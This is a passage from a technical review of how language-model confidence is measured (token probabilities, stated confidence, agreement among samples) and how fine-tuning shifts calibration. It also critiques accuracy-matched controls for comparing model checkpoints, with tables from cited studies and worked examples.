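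In a separate experiment, Kim and Kang wrote an answer into the reply and let the model add only the probability. On TriviaQA, models gave the dataset's standard form of the answer 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. Across all four question sets, a correct answer received only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong answer from another model. The wording of a correct answer could therefore affect confidence more than whether the answer was right.

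When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. The prompt didn't identify who wrote either answer, and both appeared in the assistant's turn, so the preference may come from the model's belief in the answer rather than from apparent authorship. This doesn't explain the effect of moving an identical answer between turns, but it shows that the source of the rated answers affects confidence even when the turn stays the same.

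### Stated confidence before and after instruction training

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three base models with their instruction-trained versions on three multiple-choice tests. They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, then asked the model in a second prompt for the probability that this answer was correct. They restricted the reply to a number, so no confidence values were missing. Each cell below gives the base model's result first and the tuned model's second.

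| Model | Test | Accuracy (%) | Mean stated confidence (%) | ECE, stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Easy | 80.6 / 81.6 | 49.6 / 60.4 | 0.353 / 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 71.8 / 71.7 | 59.8 / 68.7 | 0.408 / 0.298 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CommonsenseQA | 85.2 / 82.5 | 27.4 / 39.0 | 0.591 / 0.470 |
| Mistral 7B | ARC-Easy | 80.1 / 83.4 | 76.6 / 93.8 | 0.108 / 0.119 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 59.6 / 59.7 | 84.9 / 91.5 | 0.366 / 0.354 |
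| Mistral 7B | CommonsenseQA | 57.4 / 69.2 | 47.9 / 92.2 | 0.249 / 0.276 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Easy | 82.2 / 82.2 | 49.2 / 90.4 | 0.330 / 0.085 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 64.1 / 68.4 | 48.2 / 91.8 | 0.166 / 0.237 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CommonsenseQA | 70.8 / 75.9 | 46.8 / 91.1 | 0.240 / 0.159 |

After tuning, stated confidence rose in all nine rows, but ECE computed from it fell in six. The base model was underconfident on average in eight rows, so a rise could bring its stated confidence closer to its accuracy. ECE computed from token probabilities rose in all nine rows. Whether tuning improved or harmed calibration therefore depends on how confidence is measured, even for the same models and answers.

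Llama's results look much like those of a model that always states the same confidence. Its mean confidence was between 47% and 49% on all three tests before tuning and between 90% and 92% afterwards, although its accuracy varied much more. Raising a constant confidence from 48% to 91% lowers ECE if accuracy is above about 70%, the midpoint, and raises it if accuracy is lower. This matches the fall in ECE on ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA and the rise on MMLU. The lower ECE on two tests is therefore no evidence that Llama became better at judging its answers. But means can hide differences between individual answers, and the paper doesn't report AUROC.

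*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a weak correlation between stated and token-probability confidence in base models (0.26) and almost none in instruction-trained ones (−0.005). Here too, the tuned models often had values close to the maximum on both measures, which leaves little variation to correlate.

Llama 3.1 8B's results on MMLU also show how much ECE depends on which answers the model rates. After tuning, its ECE was 0.237 when Proskurina and colleagues asked about its own answers and 0.513 when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option in the assistant's turn. The prompts also differed, but the choice of answers alone could raise ECE this much. If the tuned model gave all four options the 92% confidence it gave its own answers, its ECE would be 0.67. The base model's average confidence of 48% was too low for its own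 answers, 64% of which were right, but would be too high for all four options, only a quarter of which are right.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers may raise a model's stated confidence even when its ECE improves. Wang and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, which had already been through chat tuning. Averaged over eight maths tests, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.2%, and the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.344 to 0.315. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which rose from about 94% to 96%. ECE then fell only because accuracy rose faster than confidence. On eight general reasoning tests, accuracy fell from 45.4% to 43.9% and ECE rose from 0.469 to 0.515. Under the same assumption, mean confidence rose from about 92% to 95%, so higher confidence and lower accuracy both increased ECE.

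## Measuring agreement among samples, and comparing the three measures

Sampling consistency needs only repeated answers to the same question, not token probabilities or a question about confidence, so it works with any model that returns text. But the result depends on how the researcher samples the answers, groups them and counts the matches.

### Counting the matches

The researcher draws k replies to one prompt, groups the replies that have the same meaning, and takes the share that matches the scored answer. Studies differ in which answer they score. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) scores the most common one. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) scores a main answer and counts it as one of the samples, so it always has at least one match, itself. If a fresh sample matches the scored answer with probability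 p, the expected score is then

(1 + (k − 1)p) / k = p + (1 − p)/k.

With ten samples and p = 0.4, the expected score is 0.46. Using only the other nine samples would give 0.40 on average. The excess falls from 0.06 to 0.01 at p = 0.9, so if tuning raises p from 0.4 to 0.9, the expected score rises by 0.45 instead of 0.50.

Scoring the most common answer inflates confidence too. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the more common one in a sample makes up on average 62% of ten replies, or 56% of fifty.

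A small k also raises ECE. Suppose a model gives its top answer with probability 0.9 on every question and is right on 90% of them, so its probabilities are calibrated. With ten samples per question, all ten agree on 35% of the questions, which gives a confidence of 1.0, but only 90% of those answers are right. If each possible share of agreeing samples has its own bin, ECE is 0.07 with ten samples and 0.03 with fifty. Adding questions to the test would lower the noise floor but not this error. If tuning raised both the probability and the accuracy to 99%, the error with ten samples would fall to 0.02, even though the model was calibrated both before and after tuning.

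### Temperature and grouping

Sampling temperature divides the token scores before softmax, as temperature scaling does. Samples follow the model's own probabilities only at a temperature of 1. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the more likely one makes up 84% of samples at a temperature of 0.5. Comparing a base model at one temperature with its tuned version at another could therefore show a change in agreement that tuning did not cause.

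The rule for grouping replies can matter even more. Suppose four of ten replies read "Paris", three read "It's Paris", two read "The capital is Paris" and one reads "Lyon". Agreement is 0.4 if the researcher groups only identical strings and 0.9 if they group by meaning. As with string probabilities, fine-tuning that standardizes the wording would raise only the first score.

Researchers often use another language model to judge whether two replies mean the same thing. These judgments can be inconsistent. For example, the model may match reply A with B and B with C, but not A with C. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares each new reply only with the first member of each existing group, which settles such cases but makes the groups depend on the order of the replies.

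*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It groups each model's ten replies to a question by the word pairs they share. The replies fell into 9.3 groups on average before tuning and 3.6 after. All ten landed in one group on 1% of the questions before tuning and on 28.5% after. The paper attributes the base model's variety to its knowledge, but this grouping rule can't separate variety that comes from knowledge from variety in phrasing.

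### Narrower answers without new knowledge

Tuning can narrow the distribution over meanings as well as over phrasings. Suppose each question in a set has two plausible answers. The model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6, and that answer is right on 60% of the questions. The other answer gets 0.4 and is right on the remaining 40%. With enough samples, agreement is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose tuning raises the top answer's probability to 0.9 on every question but never changes which answer is on top. The most common answer is still right 60% of the time, while agreement rises to 0.9, so the model becomes overconfident by 30 points without learning anything about the questions. If the researcher instead scores one random reply per question, accuracy rises from 52% to 58% because the model gives its top answer more often.

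Yu and colleagues point out that when reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, every wrong reply gets zero reward, whether or not it agrees with the other wrong replies. The model can therefore settle on one wrong answer and repeat it, and its samples will then agree as much as they would on a right answer.

They tested a reward that also favours agreement among right replies and disagreement among wrong ones. Their confidence comes from the entropy of the groups:

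confidence = exp(Σ q ln q),

where q is the share of samples in each group. A six-to-four split gives 0.51 instead of 0.60, and the formula never gives more than the largest share, so its ECE isn't comparable with that of ordinary agreement. For a Qwen model on HotpotQA, the question set used in training, accuracy hardly changed (23.6% before, 24.4% after), but ECE fell from 0.305 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.841 to 0.926. Tuning can therefore make agreement a better guide to correctness if the reward aims for that. Rewarding correctness alone left this model's average ECE over four question sets almost unchanged (0.259 before, 0.258 after), so it doesn't always make agreement less reliable.

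### A theory of calibration over meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, suggests why agreement might be calibrated in a base model that wasn't trained for calibration. The theory treats the model as a classifier over groups of replies. Confidence is the probability of the most likely group, and the model is right if that group contains the correct answer.

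The theory extends an argument that Kalai and colleagues made about the total probability above one threshold, applying it separately at every level of confidence. If confidence differs from accuracy at any level, a small adjustment to the probability of the most likely group lowers the average log loss. For example, if the model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7, lowering its confidence to 0.6 reduces the average log loss on those questions by 0.023. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

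The rest of the theory is a conjecture with partial support. It assumes that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn, and that this adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers before writing the first token. To answer "Paris" less often, the model has to lower the probability of "Paris", "It's Paris" and every other reply with that meaning by the right amount. This requires predicting how often it would answer Paris, but not whether Paris is correct.

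To test this condition, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. Each add-on was trained to predict the distribution of the original model's final answers from a GSM8k problem alone. Where the add-on predicted badly, the original model also tended to be badly calibrated. Most of these cases involved step-by-step reasoning.

### Base models, tuned models and reasoning

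Nakkiran and colleagues' main experiments cover more than 650 combinations of model, question set and reply style, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 replies per question at a temperature of 1 and scored the most common answer. Two of the question sets contain maths problems and two contain factual questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size or accuracy. Tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

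An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed 1 minus its accuracy, since confidence can't exceed 1. Apart from this limit, accuracy had little relation to calibration error among the overconfident models. The theory makes no prediction for TruthfulQA, because questions about misconceptions are not typical of the training data.

The three versions of Mistral-7B provide a closer test of the training objective, because instruction training minimizes log loss and DPO doesn't. The DPO version was the worst calibrated of the three, although the paper reports the errors only in charts. This result fits the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the DPO version also had an extra round of training on new data, and the tuned models' prompts contained formatting instructions that the base model's lacked.

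Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident instead. On GSM8k, the most common answer was almost always right, but many individual replies disagreed with it. Suppose 30 of 50 replies reach the right number and the other 20 make various mistakes. Agreement is 0.6, so if the most common answer is right on nearly every such problem, the model is underconfident by almost 40 points. Tuning that raised agreement to 0.95 would reduce the gap to about 5 points. Making answers less varied can therefore improve calibration on easy maths problems, even though it harms calibration on hard questions. Tuned models that reasoned were still underconfident on GSM8k but were overconfident on harder competition-level problems.

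### Distributions that tuned models can describe but not sample

Questions with one right answer make it hard to tell whether a model's samples are too narrow, because nobody knows how often the model should give each answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, avoided this problem by specifying the distribution. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times to produce one of two options, the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. It produced the first option every time. When they asked it to state the distribution in a single call, it gave 0.70 and 0.30.

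They then compared base and tuned models on five such targets. The table shows the average total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target probabilities and the observed shares. A distance of 0 is a perfect match.

| Model | Base | Tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

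The base models were far from perfect, and Llama's tuned version came closer than its base version on one of the five targets. In OLMo-2, a model with publicly released intermediate checkpoints, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after instruction training, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Extra training alone doesn't explain this, since a version of Qwen2.5 with further pretraining, mostly on code, had a distance of 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203.

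The increase after instruction training may not contradict the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues. Although this stage minimizes log loss, the theory concerns questions like those in the training data, and the example responses may include few random draws in the proportions that an instruction asks for.

Raising the temperature is not a practical fix. For some targets, the top two options' scores differed by 14 or more, or odds of over a million to one. Restoring a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but GPT-4o's limit is 2.

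GPT-4o's descriptions were accurate, but the prompt contained the target, so the model only had to repeat it. A test by Jang and colleagues is more informative because it gave GPT-4o 100 opinion survey questions without the results. When GPT-4o answered as 100 different simulated respondents, the distribution of its answers was a distance of 0.46 from the real one. When it estimated the distribution in one call, the distance was 0.22. The simulated respondents' answers also varied little. In a smaller test, 57% of the combinations of respondent and question produced the same answer in all 50 calls.

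The study shows that a model can give the same answer every time and still be able to describe a distribution in which other answers are common. It excludes factual recall, so it doesn't show that a tuned model's stated confidence is more accurate than the agreement among its samples.

### One question through all three measures

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model answers Canberra. Token-probability confidence then concerns the exact string "Canberra", while sampling consistency counts every fresh sample that means Canberra, whatever its wording. The table shows the effects of three possible changes, separately and together. (The numbers are invented.)

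| | Probability of the string | Stated confidence | Agreement by meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before tuning | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Tuning standardizes the wording | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Tuning raises the stated number | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Tuning narrows the range of answers | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| All three changes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Before tuning, only half of the replies that mean Canberra consist of just that word, so the probability of the string "Canberra" is half the agreement among samples. After all three changes, the measures give the same value, which could make them seem to measure the same thing.

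Suppose that, at each stage, the model has the same confidences on every question as it does on this one, and that it answers 60% of the questions correctly both before and after tuning. ECE from agreement rises from 0 to 0.30, and ECE from stated confidence rises from 0.10 to 0.30. ECE from the string's probability is 0.30 both times, because the model goes from 30 points underconfident to 30 points overconfident. A researcher who used only token probabilities and ECE would report no change in calibration.

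When a model answers directly with one token and the researcher samples at a temperature of 1, agreement on an answer (the share of samples that give it) estimates that token's probability. The two measures differ when the model reasons before answering. Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning paths lead to B and 40% to C, and the token probability of the chosen letter is 0.99 at the end of each path. Agreement on B is then only about 0.60.

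Stated confidence is less directly connected to the answers, because the model produces it as separate text. Yu and colleagues found that a model trained to report its confidence stated different levels even for replies with the same meaning.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for signals of accuracy and stated confidence in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output, by fitting a linear predictor for each. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the two predictors used nearly orthogonal directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. This suggests that the model doesn't simply read out the accuracy signal when it states its confidence. The signals could still be related, because two predictors can use different directions and make correlated predictions. When Miao and Ungar instead compared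 average activations for high and low values, the similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it also solved the problem.

They also changed the stated confidence of the tuned Qwen2.5 7B directly, by pushing its activations along a direction taken from its base model. This moved the average from 88% down to 39% or up to 99%. They did this only while the model was rating its confidence, so its answers stayed the same. Because the direction came from the base model, part of the mechanism behind stated confidence already exists before chat tuning.

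### Comparisons on the same answers

Studies disagree on which measure is best. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than agreement in most of their tests. Of the other comparisons that Kim and Kang review, one found token probabilities better for less common questions, and another found agreement better than stated confidence.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compares agreement, stated confidence and P(True) for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test. The rank correlation measures how closely the order of the confidences follows correctness, and is 0 if there is no relation.

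| Measure | Usable questions | Rank correlation (95% interval) | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement among samples | 50 | 0.31 (0.05 to 0.57) | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | 39 | 0.21 (−0.10 to 0.49) | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 50 | 0.19 (−0.10 to 0.45) | 0.39 |

The intervals are too wide to rank the measures, and the 39 questions with usable stated confidences may be easier or harder than the rest. Ding also averaged the ranks of the three measures, which gave an ECE of only 0.13. This may be a coincidence, because ranks scaled from 0 to 1 average about 0.5 for any model, and GPT-4.1 mini was right on about half of the GPQA questions in the larger part of the study.

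That larger part consists of 265,000 samples, 50 per question, that 53 graduate students collected for a course. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 had an average agreement of 0.89 and an accuracy of 48%, while GPT-4.1 mini had an average agreement of 0.82 and an accuracy of 52% on the same questions. Their ECEs were 0.41 and 0.30, exactly the differences between agreement and accuracy. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. This compares two models rather than one model before and after tuning, but it shows that higher agreement need not come with higher accuracy.

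By contrast, when GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, agreement barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.79, while accuracy rose from 52% to 58% and ECE fell from 0.30 to 0.22. Most of the drop in ECE came from extra correct answers, not from lower confidence.

In multiple-choice tests, samples can also agree because the model prefers certain positions. When Ding reordered the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer across the orders on only 35% of them. Its accuracy dropped from 50% to 29%, although the intervals overlap. If the order is fixed, a position preference favors the same option in every sample, so the samples can agree on a letter regardless of the answer it labels. Shuffling the options between samples would reduce this effect.

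*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for sampling. For Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.554 for stated confidence, 0.701 for the entropy of the first token's probabilities and 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten samples.

The last figure appears to depend on the answer key. The study derives its training signal from the number of correct samples, and it attributes the 0.999 to the fact that questions with ten correct samples are almost always answered correctly and questions with none almost never are. Counting correct samples requires knowing the right answer, so a model could not provide this count to a user as a confidence. The count also differs from agreement. If a model gave the same right answer ten times on half the questions and the same wrong answer ten times on the other half, agreement would be 1.0 on every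 question and have an AUROC of 0.5, while the number of correct samples would have an AUROC of 1. The study therefore doesn't show that agreement beats the other two measures.

Cacioli also used the counts of correct samples as targets to train Gemma's stated confidence. The preregistered version of the experiment failed, but a later variant raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.774. With shuffled targets, the AUROC was 0.501, so the gain didn't come from learning the format. The trained model stated either 5% or 95% on almost every question, each about half the time. It was right on 22% of the questions where it stated 5% and 77% of those where it stated 95%. Its signed gap is therefore close to 0, but its ECE is about 0.18. Accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, so the training also changed the answers, and the higher AUROC can't be attributed to the change in stated confidence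 alone.

### When only one measure moves

If only the string's probability rises after tuning, the model is probably using more standard wording. The researcher can check by adding up the probabilities of replies with the same meaning, or by sampling replies and grouping them by meaning. If the total for the answer is unchanged, the model gives that answer the same probability as before, and a change in ECE comes from how the researcher measures confidence.

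If fine-tuning changes only the stated confidence, the answers are as stable as before. The new confidence scores may still be more useful, but only if they are closer to the model's accuracy or better separate right answers from wrong ones.

If agreement changes but the other two measures don't, the change is harder to explain when the model answers directly with a single token, because agreement should then match the token's probability. Possible causes to check are a different sampling temperature, too few samples, or letter probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. If the model reasons first, the change can be real, because its reasoning paths may now lead to the same answer more often, even if the model was already nearly certain of its letter at the end of each path.

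In each of these cases, the finding applies only to the measure that moved, so "the model became more confident" is too broad a description. A rise in all three measures is also not three independent pieces of evidence, because token probabilities and agreement both come from the same distribution over replies. Tuning that narrows this distribution can raise both, whether or not the favoured answer is right.

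## Comparing two checkpoints at equal accuracy

Two checkpoints rarely have the same accuracy, and a difference in accuracy can change ECE no matter how the researcher measures confidence. Yang and colleagues try to remove this effect with three comparisons in which both models have the same accuracy. They designed these for pairs of different models, but the formulas work just as well for two checkpoints of one model.

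### Three ways to equalize accuracy

The shared-outcome comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If n₁ questions are right for both and n₀ are wrong for both, each model has an accuracy of

n₁ / (n₁ + n₀)

on the questions that remain. The researcher then computes each model's ECE on those questions alone.

Reweighting keeps every answer but changes how much each one counts. If the more accurate model has accuracy h and the other has accuracy l, the more accurate model's answers get these weights:

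- right answers: l / h
- wrong answers: (1 − l) / (1 − h)

For example, if h is 0.8 and l is 0.6, each of the more accurate model's right answers gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong answer a weight of 2, which brings its weighted accuracy to 0.6. Bin sizes, accuracies and mean confidences use these weights, while the less accurate model's answers keep a weight of 1. Discarding right answers at random would also bring the accuracy down to 0.6, but it would waste data and add sampling noise.

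The shared-pool comparison changes what the models rate. Both models answer every question, both answers go into a pool, and each model states its confidence in every answer in the pool, including the other model's. Each question-answer pair then counts as one case, so the Brier score, for instance, is

Σ (confidence in the answer − 1 if it is correct, 0 if not)² / number of pairs.

Both models rate the same pairs, so the share of right answers is the same for both.

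### How often the ranking reversed

Yang and colleagues applied the three controls to the eight pairs of models and five tests on which they had compared accuracy gaps with ECE gaps. Three pairs differ in size: Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). Three more compare a Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off, and the last two compare a GPT-OSS model at high and low reasoning effort. FreshQA and TriviaQA ask for facts, while GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and part of LiveBench require more reasoning. With three measures of confidence (stated confidence, P(True) and agreement among ten samples), this makes 120 combinations of pair, test and measure.

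The table shows the stated confidence of two pairs on TriviaQA. Each cell gives the smaller model first.

| | Qwen2.5 7B / 72B | Llama 3.1 8B / 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (%) | 41.4 / 71.7 | 59.9 / 79.1 |
| ECE, all answers | 0.328 / 0.206 | 0.299 / 0.189 |
| ECE, shared outcomes | 0.270 / 0.276 | 0.183 / 0.183 |
| ECE, reweighted | 0.328 / 0.400 | 0.299 / 0.295 |
| ECE, shared pool | 0.284 / 0.186 | 0.236 / 0.188 |

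On all answers, the larger model in each pair has an ECE 11 or 12 points lower. On shared outcomes, this advantage disappears. After reweighting, Qwen2.5 72B does 7 points worse than the 7B model. In the shared pool, however, both larger models keep a clear advantage.

Yang and colleagues define a ranking reversal as a case where the model with the better score on all answers has the worse score under a control. For pairs that differ in size, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53%, depending on the measure, the metric and the control. For pairs that differ in reasoning, it reached 65%, for agreement among samples in the shared pool. These rates come from few cases. Three pairs on five tests make 15 comparisons, so 53% is 8 of 15, and 65% is consistent with 13 of 20.

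If two models were equally well calibrated after controlling for accuracy, chance alone would produce a reversal rate of about 50%. The rates therefore suggest that the apparent advantage often disappears, not that smaller models or models with less reasoning are better calibrated.

Any change of sign counts as a reversal, however small. The Llama pair counts as one on shared outcomes because the unrounded values differ by 0.001. To find out how many reversals could be due to chance, Yang and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times. Across ECE and the Brier score, 265 of 720 comparisons were reversals, and 122 of these persisted in at least 95% of the resamples. For ECE, 86 of the 120 combinations had a reversal under at least one control, but only 31 had one in which the 95% intervals for both the original and the controlled difference excluded zero.

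Reversals were much less common when the two accuracies differed by less than 0.1. Above 0.1, their frequency didn't keep increasing with the gap. Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic, since equal accuracies make every weight 1, so reweighting changes nothing.

The pattern also appeared when answers could earn partial credit. Across 500 programming problems, scored by the share of tests the code passed, Qwen2.5 72B's ECE was 8.0 points lower than the 7B model's. But it was 5.9 points higher on problems where both models earned the same score, and 8.5 points higher after reweighting.

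Most comparisons kept enough data to be useful. The shared-outcome sets retained a median of 78.0% of the questions and never less than 55.2%. For reweighting, the relevant figure is the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted answers that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where w is an answer's weight. Its median was 89.7% of the actual number of answers, but the minimum was 14.4%. It is low when a few wrong answers carry much of the weight. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B got only 29 of the 200 LiveBench questions wrong, and reweighting to the 47.0% accuracy it had without reasoning makes those 29 answers count for 53% of the total.

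Some of the published values look like errors. On LiveBench, Llama 3.1 70B has exactly the same ECE and Brier score for stated confidence as for P(True), both on all answers and in the shared pool. On FreshQA, reweighting changes the ECE of the less accurate Llama model from 0.507 to 0.472, although all its weights should be 1. The reversal rates may therefore be less reliable than the resampling suggests.

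### Two perfectly calibrated checkpoints

A control for accuracy should not indicate miscalibration when comparing two perfectly calibrated checkpoints. The following test is an original calculation with invented numbers, not a result from Yang and colleagues. One checkpoint gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60 of 100 questions right. The other always gives 0.8 and gets 80 right.

| | 0.8 checkpoint right | 0.8 checkpoint wrong |
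| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 checkpoint right | 55 | 5 |
| 0.6 checkpoint wrong | 25 | 15 |

The shared-outcome comparison keeps the 55 questions that both checkpoints got right and the 15 that both got wrong. Accuracy on these 70 is 55/70, or 0.786. Reweighting lowers the 0.8 checkpoint's accuracy to 0.6 but leaves its confidence at 0.8.

| Comparison | ECE, 0.6 checkpoint | ECE, 0.8 checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
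| All answers | 0 | 0 |
| Shared outcomes | 0.186 | 0.014 |
| Reweighted to an accuracy of 0.6 | 0 | 0.200 |

Both controls produce a false calibration error, one in each checkpoint. Retention (70%) and effective sample size (80%) can't be used to detect these errors because they measure how much data is left, not whether the comparison is valid.

The result of reweighting also depends on the target accuracy. If the researcher reweights the 0.6 checkpoint up to 0.8 instead, that checkpoint gets the false ECE of 0.20. With a target of 0.7, each checkpoint gets a false ECE of 0.10.

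The shared-outcome result depends on how much the two checkpoints' right answers overlap. If the 0.8 checkpoint gets right every question the 0.6 checkpoint gets right, accuracy on the shared set is 0.75 and the 0.6 checkpoint's ECE is 0.15. If their right answers are unrelated, 48 questions are right for both and 8 are wrong for both, so accuracy on the shared set is 0.857 and the 0.6 checkpoint's ECE is 0.257. Its confidence and its accuracy on the full test are the same in both cases.

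### Why selecting by outcome distorts calibration

Both controls treat right and wrong answers differently, which changes how often the model is right at a given confidence. Suppose that an answer at some confidence is right with probability p. Let k₁ be the share of right answers at that confidence that the comparison keeps, or the weight it gives them, and k₀ the same for wrong answers. Among the answers that count, the probability of being right is

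p′ = k₁p / (k₁p + k₀(1 − p)).

In terms of odds, this is

p′ / (1 − p′) = (k₁ / k₀) × p / (1 − p).

Unless p is 0 or 1, a calibrated model stays calibrated only if k₁ and k₀ are equal at every confidence.

Reweighting the 0.8 checkpoint with k₁ = 0.75 and k₀ = 2 lowers its odds of being right from 4 to 1.5, a probability of 0.6. Restricting the comparison to shared outcomes leaves 55 of the 0.6 checkpoint's 60 right answers but only 15 of its 40 wrong ones, so its odds rise from 1.5 to 3.67 and its probability of being right rises to 0.786. For the 0.8 checkpoint, 69% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones remain. Its false error is so small because these shares are similar.

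The same problem occurs when confidence varies between answers. Suppose a calibrated model uses the whole range of confidence, and reweighting lowers its accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6. Answers given with 0.9 confidence are then right 77% of the time, and answers given with 0.5 confidence are right 27% of the time, so the model looks overconfident at both levels.

Statisticians know the same problem from weather and economic forecasts. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated forecasts of a number, including the best possible forecast and one that was deliberately 2.5 too high. Across all cases, the best forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the biased one 6.96. But when only the cases with unusually high outcomes were counted, about 5% of the total, the biased forecast did better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12. Selecting cases by the forecast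 rather than the outcome avoids this problem. A researcher can therefore safely restrict a comparison of language models to, for example, answers with a confidence above 0.7, because at any given confidence this filter treats right and wrong answers the same.

After reweighting, the Brier score no longer rewards honest confidence, so it is no longer a proper scoring rule. The 0.8 checkpoint scores 0.28, but it would get a better score of 0.24 if it gave a confidence of 0.6, which is wrong for its actual answers. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) finds that weighted scores can be useful for studying particular outcomes, but it only considers weightings that keep the score proper.

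### The assumption behind reweighting

Reweighting assumes that the two models have similar distributions of confidence when they are right, and similar distributions when they are wrong. Yang and colleagues' argument about accuracy and ECE relies on much the same assumption, which they call "conditional exchangeability". The two calibrated checkpoints don't satisfy it. When it holds, reweighting estimates the ECE that the more accurate model would have if it made more mistakes but its distributions of confidence on right answers and on wrong ones each stayed the same.

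Whether this estimate is correct depends on why a model gives the confidence it does. A checkpoint that gives 0.8 on every question would still give 0.8 if harder questions lowered its accuracy to 0.6, so it really would be overconfident by 20 points. A checkpoint whose confidence varies with difficulty would give about 0.6 on those questions. The two look identical on a test where both are right 80% of the time. Reweighting their answers from that test can't distinguish them, but testing them on harder questions could.

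This matters for the reversal in the Qwen2.5 pair on TriviaQA. Reweighting raised the 72B model's ECE by 0.194. If the model was overconfident in every bin, reweighting would have raised the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model with the same accuracy, and the same difference between its mean confidence on right and wrong answers, from 0 to at least 0.194. After reweighting, the 72B model's ECE was only 0.072 higher than the 7B model's, so this reversal is no evidence that the 72B model is worse calibrated.

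Yang and colleagues advise reading the three comparisons together, with reweighting as the default, shared outcomes as a check on it, and the shared pool as a diagnostic. They treat agreement among the three as a sign that the conclusion is stable, and disagreement as a sign that it depends on the choice of control. The first two controls disagree for the 0.6 and 0.8 checkpoints, so following this advice would prevent a false conclusion.

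On a harder test, though, the two controls can agree and both be wrong. Suppose two calibrated checkpoints answer 100 questions, one always with a confidence of 0.2 and the other always with 0.4. Both get the same 15 questions right and the same 55 wrong. Accuracy on these 70 shared outcomes is 0.214, so the ECE is 0.014 for the 0.2 checkpoint and 0.186 for the 0.4 checkpoint. Reweighting the 0.4 checkpoint to an accuracy of 0.2 gives it an ECE of 0.20. Both controls therefore make the more accurate checkpoint look miscalibrated, although it is perfectly calibrated. In the data of Yang and colleagues, the two controls agreed on whether the ranking reversed in 79.2% of cases, but such agreement doesn't show that either is right.

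Comparing confidence only on questions that both models got wrong has the same problem. Yang and colleagues suggest that higher confidence on these questions can reveal overconfidence that a better overall score hides. But on the 15 questions that both checkpoints in the first example got wrong, one gives a confidence of 0.8 and the other 0.6, and neither is overconfident.

### Rating a frozen pool of answers

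The shared pool avoids this fault because it doesn't select or weight answers by whether the model being tested got the question right. Every answer in the pool counts equally for both models. If a model's ratings match how often the answers in the pool are right, its true ECE is 0, whatever the other model does.

Yang and colleagues build a new pool of answers for each pair of models. For a series of checkpoints, the researcher can instead collect the answers once and have every checkpoint rate the same pool. Adding a checkpoint then doesn't change the earlier results. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to rate the four options of each MMLU question. Those options form a pool of this kind, in which a quarter of the answers are right.

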